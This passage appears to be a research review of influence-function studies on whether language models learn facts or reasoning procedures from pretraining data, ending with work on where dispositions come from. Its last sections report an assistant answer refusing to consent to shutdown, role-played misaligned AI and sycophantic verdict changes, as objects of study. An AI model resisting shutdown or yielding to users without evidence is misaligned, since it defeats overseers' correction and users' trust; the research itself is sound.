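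To check whether the sample lacked the answers, Ruis and colleagues searched part of it outside the top 500 documents. They found steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems there. For (5 + 4) * 2, for example, a document containing 5 + 4 = 9 ranked 2,140th. They also found all the steps for one more problem, in documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million. The second is near the bottom of the ranking, where documents make the completion less likely.

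For arithmetic, the sample contained many of the steps, and most of the documents containing them had little influence. The evidence is much thinner for the slope and linear-equation problems, because the same search found only three steps for all of them together. The sample may therefore have contained almost no answers that could have reached the top 500.

Another comparison by the team suggests that documents with answers to reasoning steps are less influential than documents with factual answers, but not always unimportant. For the smaller model, 9 of the 43 documents they found with answers to reasoning steps ranked in the top 1,000 for influence, compared with 35 of the 73 with factual answers. For the larger model, the figures were 4 of 7 and 15 of 17. All these shares are probably too high, because the team searched the top of each ranking more thoroughly than the rest.

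### Documents that show how to find a slope

For the slope queries, the team also looked for documents with a formula or code for the slope between two points. These appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 queries with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. The team found 20 such documents in total, 7 with code and 13 with equations.

One highly influential document for slope queries contains a JavaScript function that takes the coordinates of two points and returns the equation of the line through them. It first checks whether the line is vertical. If not, it calculates

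m = (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1)

and then b = y1 - m * x1, the point where the line crosses the y-axis. For the points (94, 62) and (95, 19), the first formula gives (19 - 62) / (95 - 94) = -43, exactly the calculation in the model's completion. The second gives b = 62 + 43 * 94 = 4,104, which the slope question doesn't need.

The function shows that the difference in y is divided by the difference in x, and that both subtractions must take the points in the same order. It contains none of the numbers in the query, but a model that learned these two rules could apply them to any pair of points, as long as it could also subtract and divide.

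The same few documents that the team identified as showing how to find a slope recurred often, especially for the larger model. Each model's top-100 lists for the 20 queries have 2,000 places in total. Eight of these documents filled 51 places for the larger model (only 2.6%), so each appeared for about six queries on average. For the smaller model, 18 documents filled 38 places (1.9%), or about two queries each.

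To find out what the other documents contained, the team asked Command R+ to label the top 500 documents for every reasoning query. For the smaller model's slope queries, it labelled about a quarter of the 10,000 query-document pairs as mathematics that calculates the slope between two points, and about a sixth as code that does so. It applied a broader label, similar arithmetic on similar numbers, to almost three quarters. For linear equations, the most common label by far was for mathematics that contains linear equations but doesn't show the procedure for solving them.

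These labels are rough. The team dropped one of them, "reasoning traces", after finding that Command R+ applied it to almost any document. The counts also have no comparison with randomly chosen documents, so they don't show how unusual the top-ranked documents are.

The two models also differ in which documents influence them most. Only 6 of the 20 slope documents reached the top 100 for both. The models' influence scores for the same slope questions had an average correlation of 0.03, although both had trained on the same data. A page that explains slopes may therefore influence one model much more than another.

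### Code and question-and-answer forums

The source datasets of the top documents also differ between facts and reasoning. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that includes many programming forums, supplied far more of the top 50 documents for reasoning queries than expected from its share of the corpus: 50 times as many for the smaller model and 62 times as many for the larger one. A dataset of mathematics and trivia supplied more than 20 times as many as expected for both models. Between ranks 5,000 and 50,000, other code appeared about twice as often as expected for reasoning but only half as often as expected for facts.

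When the team classified the documents that appeared most often among the top 5,000 for the smaller model's reasoning queries, the great majority were code, and so were most of those that appeared most often among the bottom 5,000. Code therefore includes many documents that make these worked answers more likely and many that make them less likely. Its prevalence at the top is not enough to conclude that code teaches models to reason. A programming page could plausibly have either effect, for example by teaching a method or by making an explanation in ordinary prose less likely. The team leaves open which kinds of code have which effect.

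They also examined control queries, which look like reasoning queries but need no reasoning. One gives the slope of a line as -22, then asks for the slope with an instruction to think step by step. StackExchange and code were overrepresented for these queries too, so they may appear in the rankings partly because of how the questions and answers look. Papers from arXiv were less overrepresented for the controls than for the real problems, so they are more likely to matter for reasoning itself.

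Besides the influence scores, Ruis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aryabumi and colleagues, which found that code in pretraining is important for reasoning performance. That finding is about code as a part of the training data, whereas the influence scores are about single documents.

### Shared method or shared wording

Worked answers to problems of one type usually resemble each other in wording and layout as well as in method. Either could produce the correlations between queries, and the formula for the influence score shows why. For each query, let v be the query gradient after multiplication by the inverse curvature matrix, so that v = (G + λI)⁻¹∇f(θ). A document's score is then minus the dot product of v and the document gradient. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the document gradients, the correlation between the scores for queries 1 and 2 is

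v₁ᵀΣv₂ / √(v₁ᵀΣv₁ · v₂ᵀΣv₂)

This expression measures how similarly the two completions respond to changes in the parameters, giving more weight to the directions in which document gradients vary most. It does not include any individual document. If two completions have nearly the same text, they will respond similarly whether the model learned a method from the documents or only a way of phrasing explanations. A high correlation therefore shows that two answers share influence, but not what that influence consists of.

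The team used control queries to test whether superficial resemblance is enough to make queries correlate. With the smaller model, the control query about a slope of -22 had an average correlation of 0.05 with the real slope queries, compared with their average of 0.32 with each other. For each type of problem, the team then found the highest correlation between a query of that type and any query of another kind, and counted how many of the 190 pairs within the type exceeded it.

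| Type of problem | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation | Highest correlation within the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion parameters | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Slopes | 7 billion parameters | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7 billion parameters | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion parameters | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |

Only 5 of 780 pairs of factual queries passed this test for the smaller model, and none did for the larger one. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the correlations between linear equations come mainly from superficial similarities, which they connect to the larger model's less reliable performance on such equations. For slopes, they argue that most of the correlation comes from the shared procedure, though formatting also contributes.

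Two queries that share no method can correlate above the threshold. The threshold for the larger model's slope queries was 0.30, but two of that model's control queries, one about the slope of a line and the other about the number of bananas on a tree, had a correlation of 0.35 with each other. Their completions are worded very differently. Pairs of controls did not count toward the threshold, so some of the 138 slope pairs have correlations no higher than that of a pair that shares no method.

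Formatting alone can produce even higher correlations. Two of the smaller model's factual queries, one about the chemical symbol for gold and the other about housefly larvae, had a correlation of 0.63. Both completions are short sentences that repeat the question and put the answer in quotation marks. But two slope completions that used the same formula and reached the same answer had a correlation of only 0.55, apparently because one had fewer line breaks.

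Correlations around 0.9 are well above any the team found for queries that share only their formatting. But they occurred where both method and formatting matched, and no control query keeps the wording of a long worked answer while removing the calculation. The closest control pair gives the number of children on a bus in one query and marbles in a jar in the other, then asks for that number. Their correlation was 0.38, but each completion is only one short sentence. A more direct test would be to have the model solve the same slope problems by the same method in very different words. If the correlations stayed high, wording couldn't explain them.

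It would also help to measure each document's influence on separate parts of the completion, since a score for the whole completion combines them. Much of the completion's information content may lie in its phrasing, because the model can copy many of the numbers from the prompt once the phrasing is set. If the JavaScript document raised the probability of the line with (19 - 62) / (95 - 94), that would be better evidence of a learned procedure than if it raised the probability of the opening sentence.

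The scores leave out the attention layers, which makes this harder to settle. These layers move information between positions in a text, and a model could use them to put 19 and 62 in the right places in the formula. If so, the scores would miss documents that taught this skill and mostly reflect the parts of the answer that stay the same from problem to problem. Ruis and colleagues raise a similar possibility, because the particular numbers in a completion seemed to have little effect on the correlations. The choice of layers could therefore explain some of the apparent generality of influence. But it wouldn't explain why documents with the slope formula rank so high, since those documents are relevant to the method whichever layers learn it.

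### Counting phrases across a whole pretraining corpus

*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) studies the difference between facts and reasoning without relying mainly on influence scores. It examines Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and its counts come from a search of their entire pretraining corpus, the Pile (about 207 billion tokens), rather than a sample.

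They first paired phrases from each question with phrases of similar meaning from its correct answer. For each pair, they divided the number of times the two phrases occurred in the same document by the number of times the question's phrase occurred at all. This ratio estimates how strongly the corpus associates the answer with the question. They then calculated the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities the model gave to the answer phrases. A high correlation means the model's probabilities follow the corpus statistics closely, which they call distributional memorization.

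The correlation was highest for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where it exceeded 0.35 for some models. There was no significant correlation for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with worked solutions. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models generalize more when they reason. The contrast was less clear for the MMLU exam questions. With three-word phrases, correlations were higher for subjects that mainly need knowledge than for those that need reasoning, but with five-word phrases they were similar.

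The result for GSM8K is weak evidence because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, and failed attempts can't show which training documents a successful solution depends on. There was no significant correlation for OLMo models either, but these also did poorly, solving at most 7.9% of the problems in a separate test of different prompts. The measure is also based on phrases from a particular answer, so it could show that a model isn't copying those phrases, but it wouldn't detect a document that taught the method with other words and numbers.

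Wang and colleagues also estimated influence by multiplying document and test gradients at several points during pretraining. The relevant documents had the most influence on trivia answers and the least on translations. They did not include GSM8K, so this check doesn't test the claim about procedures.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses "procedural" in a different sense, to describe abstract data whose structure a few lines of code can summarize. Adding this data to standard pretraining data sped up training and improved performance on natural language, code and informal mathematics. This is direct evidence that pretraining on data without world knowledge can improve later performance, but it doesn't show that ordinary web pages explaining a method have this effect.

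### Reasoning examples in fine-tuning

The studies above all concern pretraining. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied EK-FAC to supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on example questions and answers. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mixture of 100,000 math examples and 75,000 coding examples. Examples had the most influence on answers in their own subject, but math examples also influenced coding answers, and vice versa. Math problems with symbols such as x helped coding more than conversational word problems did.

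This result resembles the transfer between tasks that Ruis and colleagues didn't find, but the two studies measured different things. Ruis and colleagues used narrow types of problem and compared influence on individual answers, while Kou and colleagues calculated influence on the average log-probability of 100 correct answers. A training example could raise that average by teaching a method or by encouraging a style of answer that suits both math and coding.

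Kou and colleagues also studied examples with long chains of reasoning. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 questions with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Harder math and coding problems had more influence on math, while easier coding problems had more influence on coding. The team then replaced easy math problems with harder ones and hard coding problems with easier ones, kept the number of examples the same, and trained the model again.

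Accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 20%, a gain of three problems out of 30. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. The opposite replacement lowered the coding score to 30.0% but raised the AIME 2024 score slightly, to 13%. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the recommended mixture improved coding by only 0.2 percentage points, and both replacements gave the same score on AIME 2025. These results therefore give the prediction about difficulty some support, but less than the doubled AIME score would on its own. Harder problems may also have longer solutions, so the recommended mixture may have given the model more mathematical text as well as harder problems.

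A second experiment bears more directly on procedures. Many of the reasoning examples include a search for another approach after reaching a correct answer. Earlier work had treated these passages as wasteful, but the influence scores indicated that they helped. When the team removed them and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench. The model had apparently learned something useful from the procedures in the examples, as well as from their answers.

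Within the most influential examples, the tokens that mattered most for math were often connecting words such as "However", "Therefore" and "Wait". For coding, they were mainly headings, code blocks and other structural markers. These tokens can occur in a solution to almost any problem, which is consistent with general influence, but again the result doesn't separate the influence of method from that of format. Each score measures influence on an average over 100 answers, so it can't show whether any one answer depended on a few examples or on many.

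## Whether facts really draw on fewer documents than reasoning

Individual documents usually influence a factual answer more than a worked reasoning answer, relative to the information in each answer. But factual answers don't necessarily depend on fewer documents. In the study that compares the two most directly, facts seem to have a larger number of highly influential documents than reasoning does.

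The table gives Ruis and colleagues' results for each sense of concentration. For strength and volatility they published curves instead of averages, so those entries have no numbers.

| Sense | 7-billion-parameter model | 35-billion-parameter model | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength per document | Higher for most facts | Higher for most facts, with a larger gap | Facts |
| Top share (average rank slope, correct answers) | Facts -0.34, reasoning -0.36 | Facts -0.32, reasoning -0.36 | Reasoning, slightly |
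| Specificity (average correlation between queries; lower is more specific) | Facts 0.06, slopes 0.32 | Facts 0.03, linear equations 0.16 | Facts |
| Volatility | Higher for facts | Higher for facts, with a larger gap | Facts |

### Why high strength doesn't mean few documents

Ruis and colleagues compared the strength of influence by ranking the documents with positive scores, adding up the scores from the top down, and dividing the running total by the completion's information content. The result was higher for most factual questions than for reasoning questions at every point in the ranking, but it was lower for a few factual questions.

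In the published curves, the running total of influence for reasoning answers generally doesn't catch up with the total for factual answers further down the document ranking. It would catch up if every answer received the same total influence, with facts getting a lot from each of a few documents and reasoning getting a little from each of many.

There is also no reason to expect a fixed total. If training had reached a minimum of the loss, the training documents' gradients would sum to zero, so each query's positive and negative scores would cancel. A completion that responds strongly to changes in the parameters would have large scores of both signs. The curves are consistent with this, since negative scores are also larger and more variable for facts. High strength may therefore reflect how sensitive a completion is to training in general as well as how much particular documents support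 it.

### What the rank slopes add

The larger model's power-law slopes are steeper for reasoning than for facts, so the top documents have a slightly larger share of the influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones. Adding up the two power laws gives the top 10 documents 7.3% of the top 500's influence for reasoning and 6.3% for facts, compared with 2% if all 500 documents had equal influence.

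For correct answers, the difference between -0.36 and -0.32 is statistically significant at the 5% level, but it is no larger than the typical spread of slopes within each group. The gap is similar for the larger model's incorrect answers (-0.38 against -0.34). For the smaller model, the slope is slightly steeper for reasoning among correct answers, but the difference disappears when the comparison includes incorrect ones.

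Ruis and colleagues are unsure about this result. The reasoning query with the steepest slope, -0.45, asks for the slope of the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92), but its most influential document is an unrelated page about a lunar eclipse. They found no other query whose top document was unrelated to it, but they noticed irrelevant documents more often in the rankings for the larger model than for the smaller one. They suspect that documents with large gradients add noise to the rankings.

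They doubt that noise explains the whole difference, because they would expect it to affect facts and reasoning equally. But the reasoning scores are weaker, and the same amount of noise distorts a ranking of weak scores more than a ranking of strong ones.

If the slopes are right, they make it even less likely that facts draw on fewer documents. Suppose the top document scores 2 for a fact and 1 for a reasoning answer, and the other documents' scores fall at the larger model's average slopes. About 76 documents would then score above 0.5 for the fact, compared with only about 7 for the reasoning answer.

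Ruis and colleagues similarly conclude from the real curves that the model relies on a larger number of highly influential documents for facts than for reasoning. They suggest that memorizing may require repetition, and also that pretraining data consists mostly of web pages and news, which are more likely to contain relevant facts than relevant reasoning. Useful documents would then continue further down the ranking for a factual question than for a reasoning question.

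### The control queries

The strength and volatility results look different when the control queries are included. Each model had ten controls that resembled factual questions and ten that resembled reasoning questions. One factual control is a description of a fictional planetary system with a nebula called the Goat Nebula, followed by a question about the nebula's name, so the model only has to repeat a name from the prompt.

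Both sets of controls (imitation facts and imitation reasoning problems) had higher strength and much higher volatility than the real reasoning queries. In this they resembled the factual queries, and worked reasoning was the exception. Worked reasoning may therefore have unusually low and uniform influence, rather than facts having unusually high influence.

Ruis and colleagues take high volatility as a sign that answers depend on rare documents, but the controls weaken that explanation too. The controls are volatile even though the model doesn't need a document that states the name of the Goat Nebula to answer correctly. Rare documents may still contribute to the volatility of facts, but high volatility alone isn't evidence that answers depend on them.

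Each control set has only ten queries, which is too few for fine comparisons. Many of the controls' completions are also only a sentence or two long, so the controls differ from the real reasoning queries in more than whether they require reasoning.

### Length, predictable text and rarity

Length alone could produce part of the gap in strength. Suppose every token in a completion carries the same number of nats and responds to training in a direction unrelated to the others. A document then makes some tokens more likely and others less likely, so its typical effect on the whole completion grows with the square root of the number of tokens, while the information content grows in proportion to that number. A completion nine times as long would therefore have a third of the strength per nat.

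Real tokens are related to one another, especially in a fixed template, so the actual effect would be smaller. But it would still lower the scores of long worked answers compared with both facts and short controls, which matches the data. Researchers could check this by asking for facts in completions as long as the worked solutions, such as a paragraph about a historical event.

The effect of predictable text is harder to guess. If the model gives a token probability p, the token's log-probability rises at a rate of 1 - p as its logit (the raw score the network assigns to it) increases, and the token carries -ln(p) nats of information. The rate per nat is almost 1 when p is 0.99, 0.72 when p is 0.5 and 0.21 when p is 0.01. Predictable tokens are thus more sensitive per nat, which should raise the strength of a formulaic solution. But phrases that appear in many documents probably depend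 on parameters with high curvature, which would lower the scores. Scoring each token separately would show which effect is larger.

Rarity could make influence scores for factual questions both higher and more variable, because a model that has seen a fact only a few times has more to learn from another copy. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, so Ruis and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the questions that both models had answered. The larger model's scores were still higher and more variable, so obscure questions don't explain the difference between the models. The team suggests that the larger model learns more from each document.

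This check doesn't settle the difference between facts and reasoning. The shared factual questions still cover unrelated subjects, while the 20 slope questions differ only in their numbers. Some of the volatility may come from comparing a varied set with a uniform one. A fairer test would use 20 facts of one kind, such as the capitals of equally well-known countries.

### Documents missing from the sample

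Ruis and colleagues also discuss an objection that would reverse their conclusion. Reasoning answers might depend on a few documents so rare that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed them for all 60 reasoning questions. The low scores would then come only from unimportant documents.

They think this is unlikely, partly because the top documents are clearly relevant and partly because the sample contains the answers to many reasoning steps, and those answers have little influence. This is a good reply for arithmetic but a weaker one for slopes and linear equations, because the search outside the top 500 documents found few of their steps.

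They also cite the correlations between queries of the same type. These correlations measure how similarly two completions respond to changes in the parameters, so they limit what a missing document could do, even though they can't show which documents the sample missed. If two slope queries have a correlation of about 0.9, a missing document would probably influence both answers or neither.

These slope answers therefore probably don't each depend on a different rare document. But the correlations don't rule out a rare document that strongly influences all of them, such as an exceptionally clear lesson on slopes. For linear equations, the average correlation of 0.16 is too low to rule out much.

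Their remaining argument is that the results don't hold for control queries that look like reasoning problems. This is evidence that superficial wording isn't the cause, but it doesn't show which documents the sample missed.

A rough calculation shows why it matters whether the answers share documents. If the sample contains an average of m decisive documents per query, and all 60 queries have separate documents, the chance of missing every one is e⁻⁶⁰ᵐ, which falls to 5% when m is only 0.05. If the sample were 1% of the corpus, this would mean five decisive documents per query in the whole corpus. A model seems unlikely to learn to subtract small numbers from five documents, and Ruis and colleagues make a similar point.

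However, if each of the three types of problem has one shared set of decisive documents, the chance of missing all three sets is e⁻³ᵐ. This chance falls to 5% only when m reaches 1, which corresponds to 100 documents per type in the whole corpus. The sample is therefore unlikely to have missed all the decisive documents if each reasoning answer has its own rare sources, but it could have missed them if a whole type of problem depends on a few dozen good explanations. Scoring a complete corpus for reasoning queries, as Chang and colleagues did for facts, would test this directly.

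### Agreement between model sizes

An answer may depend on different documents in different models. Ruis and colleagues gave 36 of their prompts to both models and, for each prompt, correlated the two models' scores across all 5 million documents. The correlations averaged 0.02, and all but one were below 0.11. The exception was the question about the capital of Belgium, where the correlation was still only 0.19 although both models answered in exactly the same words.

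The team connects this to the earlier finding by Grosse and colleagues that larger models draw on documents with a more abstract relation to the query. A coding error is unlikely to explain the result, because the team's scores correlated above 0.99 with those from a public implementation of the same method. But the result doesn't show that size is the cause. Two models of the same size might also disagree if they started from different random parameters, and the study didn't include such a pair.

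Influence scores can be useful across model sizes even when they agree little on single answers. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues (2025) used a 160-million-parameter model to find training tokens that contributed to toxic output. Suppressing these tokens also worked for larger models, up to 1 billion parameters. The selection combined evidence from many prompts about a broad tendency, so it could carry over even if the rankings for single answers did not. The models also trained on the same slice of text, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for a new corpus.

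### Reasoning and knowledge across 576 corpus regions

*Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) compares reasoning and knowledge by corpus region instead of by document. Its introduction cites the work on Cohere's models for the claim that knowledge tasks rely on fewer documents than reasoning tasks, although that work's rank slopes suggest the opposite. The paper's own results indicate that a test's subject matter and style can matter more than whether it involves reasoning.

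The study used OLMo3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining corpus, Dolma3, is public. Classifiers sorted the corpus's web pages and PDF documents into 24 topics, such as literature and health, and 24 formats, such as documentation and news articles. Each combination of topic and format is one region, which makes 576 regions. The team sampled up to 10,000 documents from each region, or 5.68 million in total.

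They chose four multiple-choice tests so that they could vary reasoning and subject separately:

| Subject | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA: everyday social situations | MMLU social sciences |
| Science and technology | ARC-Challenge: school science questions | MMLU STEM |

The completions contain only the correct answer, without worked steps, so "reasoning" here describes the test and not the text whose probability the researchers traced. They used TrackStar to score every document against each test as a whole, averaged the scores within each region, and expressed each average as standard deviations above or below the mean across regions for that test. The results therefore show which regions influence comes from, but not how strong it is or how many documents a single answer needs.

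The two reasoning tests, ARC-Challenge and SocialIQA, had dissimilar profiles across the 576 regions, whereas their profiles should have been similar if reasoning drew on its own kind of text. SocialIQA's profile had correlations of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.22 with those of the other three tests, which had correlations between 0.53 and 0.86 with one another. (The paper also gives this range as 0.76 to 0.86, but only the wider range fits its summary statistic.) Science reasoning thus resembled the two knowledge tests much more than it resembled social reasoning.

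Documentation was the highest-scoring format for ARC-Challenge and both MMLU tests, at about 2.0 to 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. For SocialIQA it reached only 0.44, while customer support reached 1.07. Matlin and colleagues conclude that SocialIQA has the most even spread of influence over topics and formats. That result seems to fit the idea that reasoning draws on a broader range of text, but the ARC-Challenge result does not, because its influence is concentrated in documentation, as it is for the knowledge tests.

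Even for SocialIQA, how flat the profile looks depends on how one treats a single region. Literature pages in the customer-support format, which are mostly short questions and answers about book clubs, have a standardized score of 16.0. The squares of the 576 standardized scores add up to about 576, so this region accounts for about 44% of the variation in the profile. It also raises the standard deviation, which moves every other region's score closer to zero and makes the rest of the profile look flatter.

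The same region affects several of the paper's other comparisons. Without it, customer support would average about 0.42 for SocialIQA, no higher than documentation. SocialIQA's correlations with the two MMLU tests would rise by roughly 0.3, because the region scores -7.3 and -5.8 on those tests. The paper also reports that social and science topics differ more for the reasoning tests, where the largest gap is 0.91, than for the knowledge tests, where it is 0.63. The 0.91 gap is for literature and comes mostly from this region. The next largest gap for the reasoning tests is 0.67, for travel.

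The book-club region shows one sign of a split between reasoning and knowledge. Its score was higher for questions the model answered correctly than for those it got wrong on both reasoning tests, and lower on both knowledge tests. But on ARC-Challenge both scores were negative (-0.8 for correct answers and -6.8 for incorrect ones), so these pages did not support even the correct answers.

SocialIQA may also represent social reasoning poorly. The team ran the same analysis on other social tests, including NegotiationToM, which asks what the people in a negotiation want and believe. Only two of the 20 highest-scoring regions for NegotiationToM contained conversational or personal writing, compared with half of the top 20 for SocialIQA. Thirteen of the NegotiationToM regions were documentation or academic writing.

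### The limits of equal sampling

Equal sampling lets the researchers measure small regions. With a proportional sample of the same size, 426 of the 576 regions would have had fewer than 10,000 documents. But the averages measure the influence of a typical document in a region, not the region's total contribution.

A high average influence per document doesn't mean that the model got most of an ability from that region of the corpus, because regions can differ greatly in size. The full corpus has about 34,000 literature pages in the customer-support format and 44 million pieces of academic writing on science and technology. If one could simply add up the scores, a typical literature page would need about 1,300 times as much influence as a typical piece of academic writing for the two regions to contribute the same total.

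A few regions also had too little text to fill their quota. The smallest, documentation about social life, had only 436 documents. The classifiers were designed for web text, so the 576 regions leave out Dolma3's separate collections of code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia. Ruis and colleagues found that code and arXiv papers were important sources for reasoning, and Wikipedia for facts, so the map omits some of the sources where a difference between facts and reasoning would be most likely to appear.

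### Unlearning the influential documents

Matlin and colleagues used machine unlearning to check whether high-scoring documents matter to the model's abilities. Unlearning is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents while trying to preserve its performance on others. For each topic and test, they made the base model unlearn the 200 documents with the most influence on that test, and compared this with unlearning 200 random documents from the same topic. With 24 topics and three random seeds, this gave 72 comparisons per test.

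| Test | Extra accuracy lost with influential documents (median, percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | -0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.17 | -0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | -0.26 | -0.43 to -0.09 |

Only SocialIQA shows a clear positive result. For MMLU STEM, the effect is significant under one test but not another. MMLU social sciences shows no significant effect, and on ARC-Challenge, targeting the influential documents did slightly less damage than targeting random ones. In another set of experiments, unlearning hardly affected ARC-Challenge whichever topic the team chose, with an average loss of 0.3 points. The model may be able to answer these questions from many redundant sources, or the influence scores may have been wrong about which documents matter. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

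Unlearning 2,000 documents from one topic at a time was no more conclusive. The education and jobs topic caused the largest average loss, including 2.7 points on SocialIQA and 2.6 on MMLU social sciences. But unlearning documents from random topics caused losses comparable to those from many single topics. Much of the damage may therefore come from the unlearning procedure rather than from losing a particular kind of text.

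Unlearning is also a limited substitute for training without the documents. Matlin and colleagues note in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a model can recover behavior that unlearning had suppressed, and that unlearning can damage related knowledge.

In a further experiment, unlearning text about social life lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points on three parts of ToMBench, a test of understanding other people's thoughts. These parts cover hints, social blunders and stories about why people say things they don't literally mean. The 95% interval was wide, from 11 to 38 points, but unlearning science and mathematics text had almost no effect on the same questions. The influence scores had not predicted the large drop from unlearning social-life text, since that topic ranked only in the middle of the 24. Across all topics, the influence ranking had almost no correlation with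 the damage from unlearning.

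## From influence on one answer to the origin of a disposition

An influence score is about one answer, but a disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. It is easy to treat evidence about an answer as evidence about a disposition. For example, when Grosse and colleagues traced the answer in which an assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, the top documents for their largest model were mostly science fiction about AIs that behave like living things. Someone might conclude that models resist shutdown because they learned to do so from science fiction. That conclusion needs four premises:

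- The high-scoring documents made the answer more likely when the model trained on them.
- The answer expresses a disposition.
- The scored documents belong to the stage of training that set the disposition.
- The content of a document shows what the model learned from it.

Any of these can be false even if the influence scores are accurate.

### Scores from a finished model

The influence scores estimate how another copy of a document would change the finished model. But the origin of a disposition depends on how the document changed the model during training, possibly trillions of tokens earlier. These effects can differ, as they can for well-known facts.

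The approximation behind the scores can also hide influence. Grosse and colleagues point out that the Gauss-Newton Hessian treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters, so it can't represent learning that requires several weight matrices to change together. Their example is the formation of induction heads, attention circuits that copy patterns from earlier in a text. If learning to maintain a consistent character requires such changes, the documents responsible could have low scores.

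A high score is therefore reasonable evidence that a document supports the answer in the finished model. A low score is only weak evidence that the document never mattered, so a kind of text may be a source even if it doesn't appear at the top of a ranking.

### One answer and a disposition

The assistant that Grosse and colleagues studied role-played a misaligned AI in many situations, often adding that the behavior was unrealistic or unethical. One prompt asked it to think like a superintelligent agent. Such replies may reflect a goal the assistant has, or they may only show that it plays whatever role a question suggests.

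To trace a disposition, researchers would need queries that cover many situations. For resistance to shutdown, these could include direct questions worded in different ways and tasks in which an AI agent learns that a newer model will replace it. Researchers would also need to vary the system prompt (the instructions that a developer puts before a conversation), include prompts with no hint of fiction, and sample many answers to each prompt to measure how often the model resists.

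Scoring only the answers that resist would mix the disposition with its topic. A story about a ship's computer might make any conversation about switching off an AI more likely, including one in which the AI agrees. A better quantity to trace is the average difference between the two kinds of answer:

f(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ln p(rᵢ | xᵢ) − ln p(aᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is one of n prompts, rᵢ is an answer that resists shutdown, and aᵢ is one that accepts it. A document's influence on f is its average score on the answers that resist minus its average score on those that accept. Suppose that for one prompt the story scores 0.05 on the answer that resists and 0.04 on the one that accepts. Its score on the difference is 0.01, so most of its influence on the answer that resists came from the topic. If it has no influence on the difference for 49 other prompts, its score across all 50 prompts is 0.0002.

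Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, used queries with similar controls to study sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who offers no new evidence. They used 240 short accounts of people's actions, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. For each account, they wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable". The user then stated an opinion, challenged the verdict or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

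Models also change their verdicts without pressure, so Huang and Cai count only the additional changes under pressure, beyond those that follow a neutral remark. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B abandoned its first verdict with an average probability of 0.46 after a neutral remark.

They also distinguish a model's average yielding across all the accounts from its item map, which records how much it yields on each one. One answer can be a poor guide to how a model behaves on average. On the peanut account, a user's disagreement raised the probability from 0.12 to 0.94 that Hermes-3 would change its verdict. For Meta's own assistant, built on the same Llama 3.1 base model, the probability rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

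### Pretraining scores and post-trained answers

The difference between these two assistants also shows why Grosse and colleagues limit their conclusions to the pretrained model's repertoire. If researchers computed influence on the base model that Hermes-3 and Meta's assistant share, any given completion would get the same scores for both, so the scores could not explain why one assistant gives that completion more often than the other.

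Scoring the post-training data as well would help, but Grosse and colleagues expect this to be harder. Fine-tuning uses few examples compared with the number of parameters, so many parameter settings fit the examples. The setting the model reaches depends on the optimizer and on what the model absorbed in pretraining, and current influence methods don't account for this. Researchers can also study checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, to find out when a disposition appears.

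### Trait directions early in pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) through 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. At each checkpoint, the model continued prompts that described a character called Alex as having one of the traits or its opposite. A judge model filtered out continuations that were incoherent or didn't express the intended trait.

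A persona vector is the difference between the model's average internal activations for the two sets of continuations. The team tested a vector by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model answered neutral prompts. They then measured how much more strongly the answers expressed the trait.

The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model wrote too poorly for the method to work, so the directions may have formed earlier. The traits developed at different rates. Steering toward evil had close to its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while steering toward humor barely worked by the end of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the model after all post-training.

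The team repeated the study on Apertus-8B, whose earliest public checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining. The results were broadly similar, except that vectors for evil taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained Apertus model.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training brings out personas that pretraining has already formed. Their results are good evidence that a pretrained model can represent these traits, but not that it tends to show them. On neutral prompts, the final pretrained OLMo-3 model scored only about 1.5 out of 100 for evil without steering, and steering it along a direction for evil raised the score by about 11 points.

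If a direction forms within the first 0.22% of training, it probably comes from text that is common throughout the corpus rather than from a few rare stories. The direction changes considerably after that point, so later text may still shape it.

### Sycophancy across the stages of training

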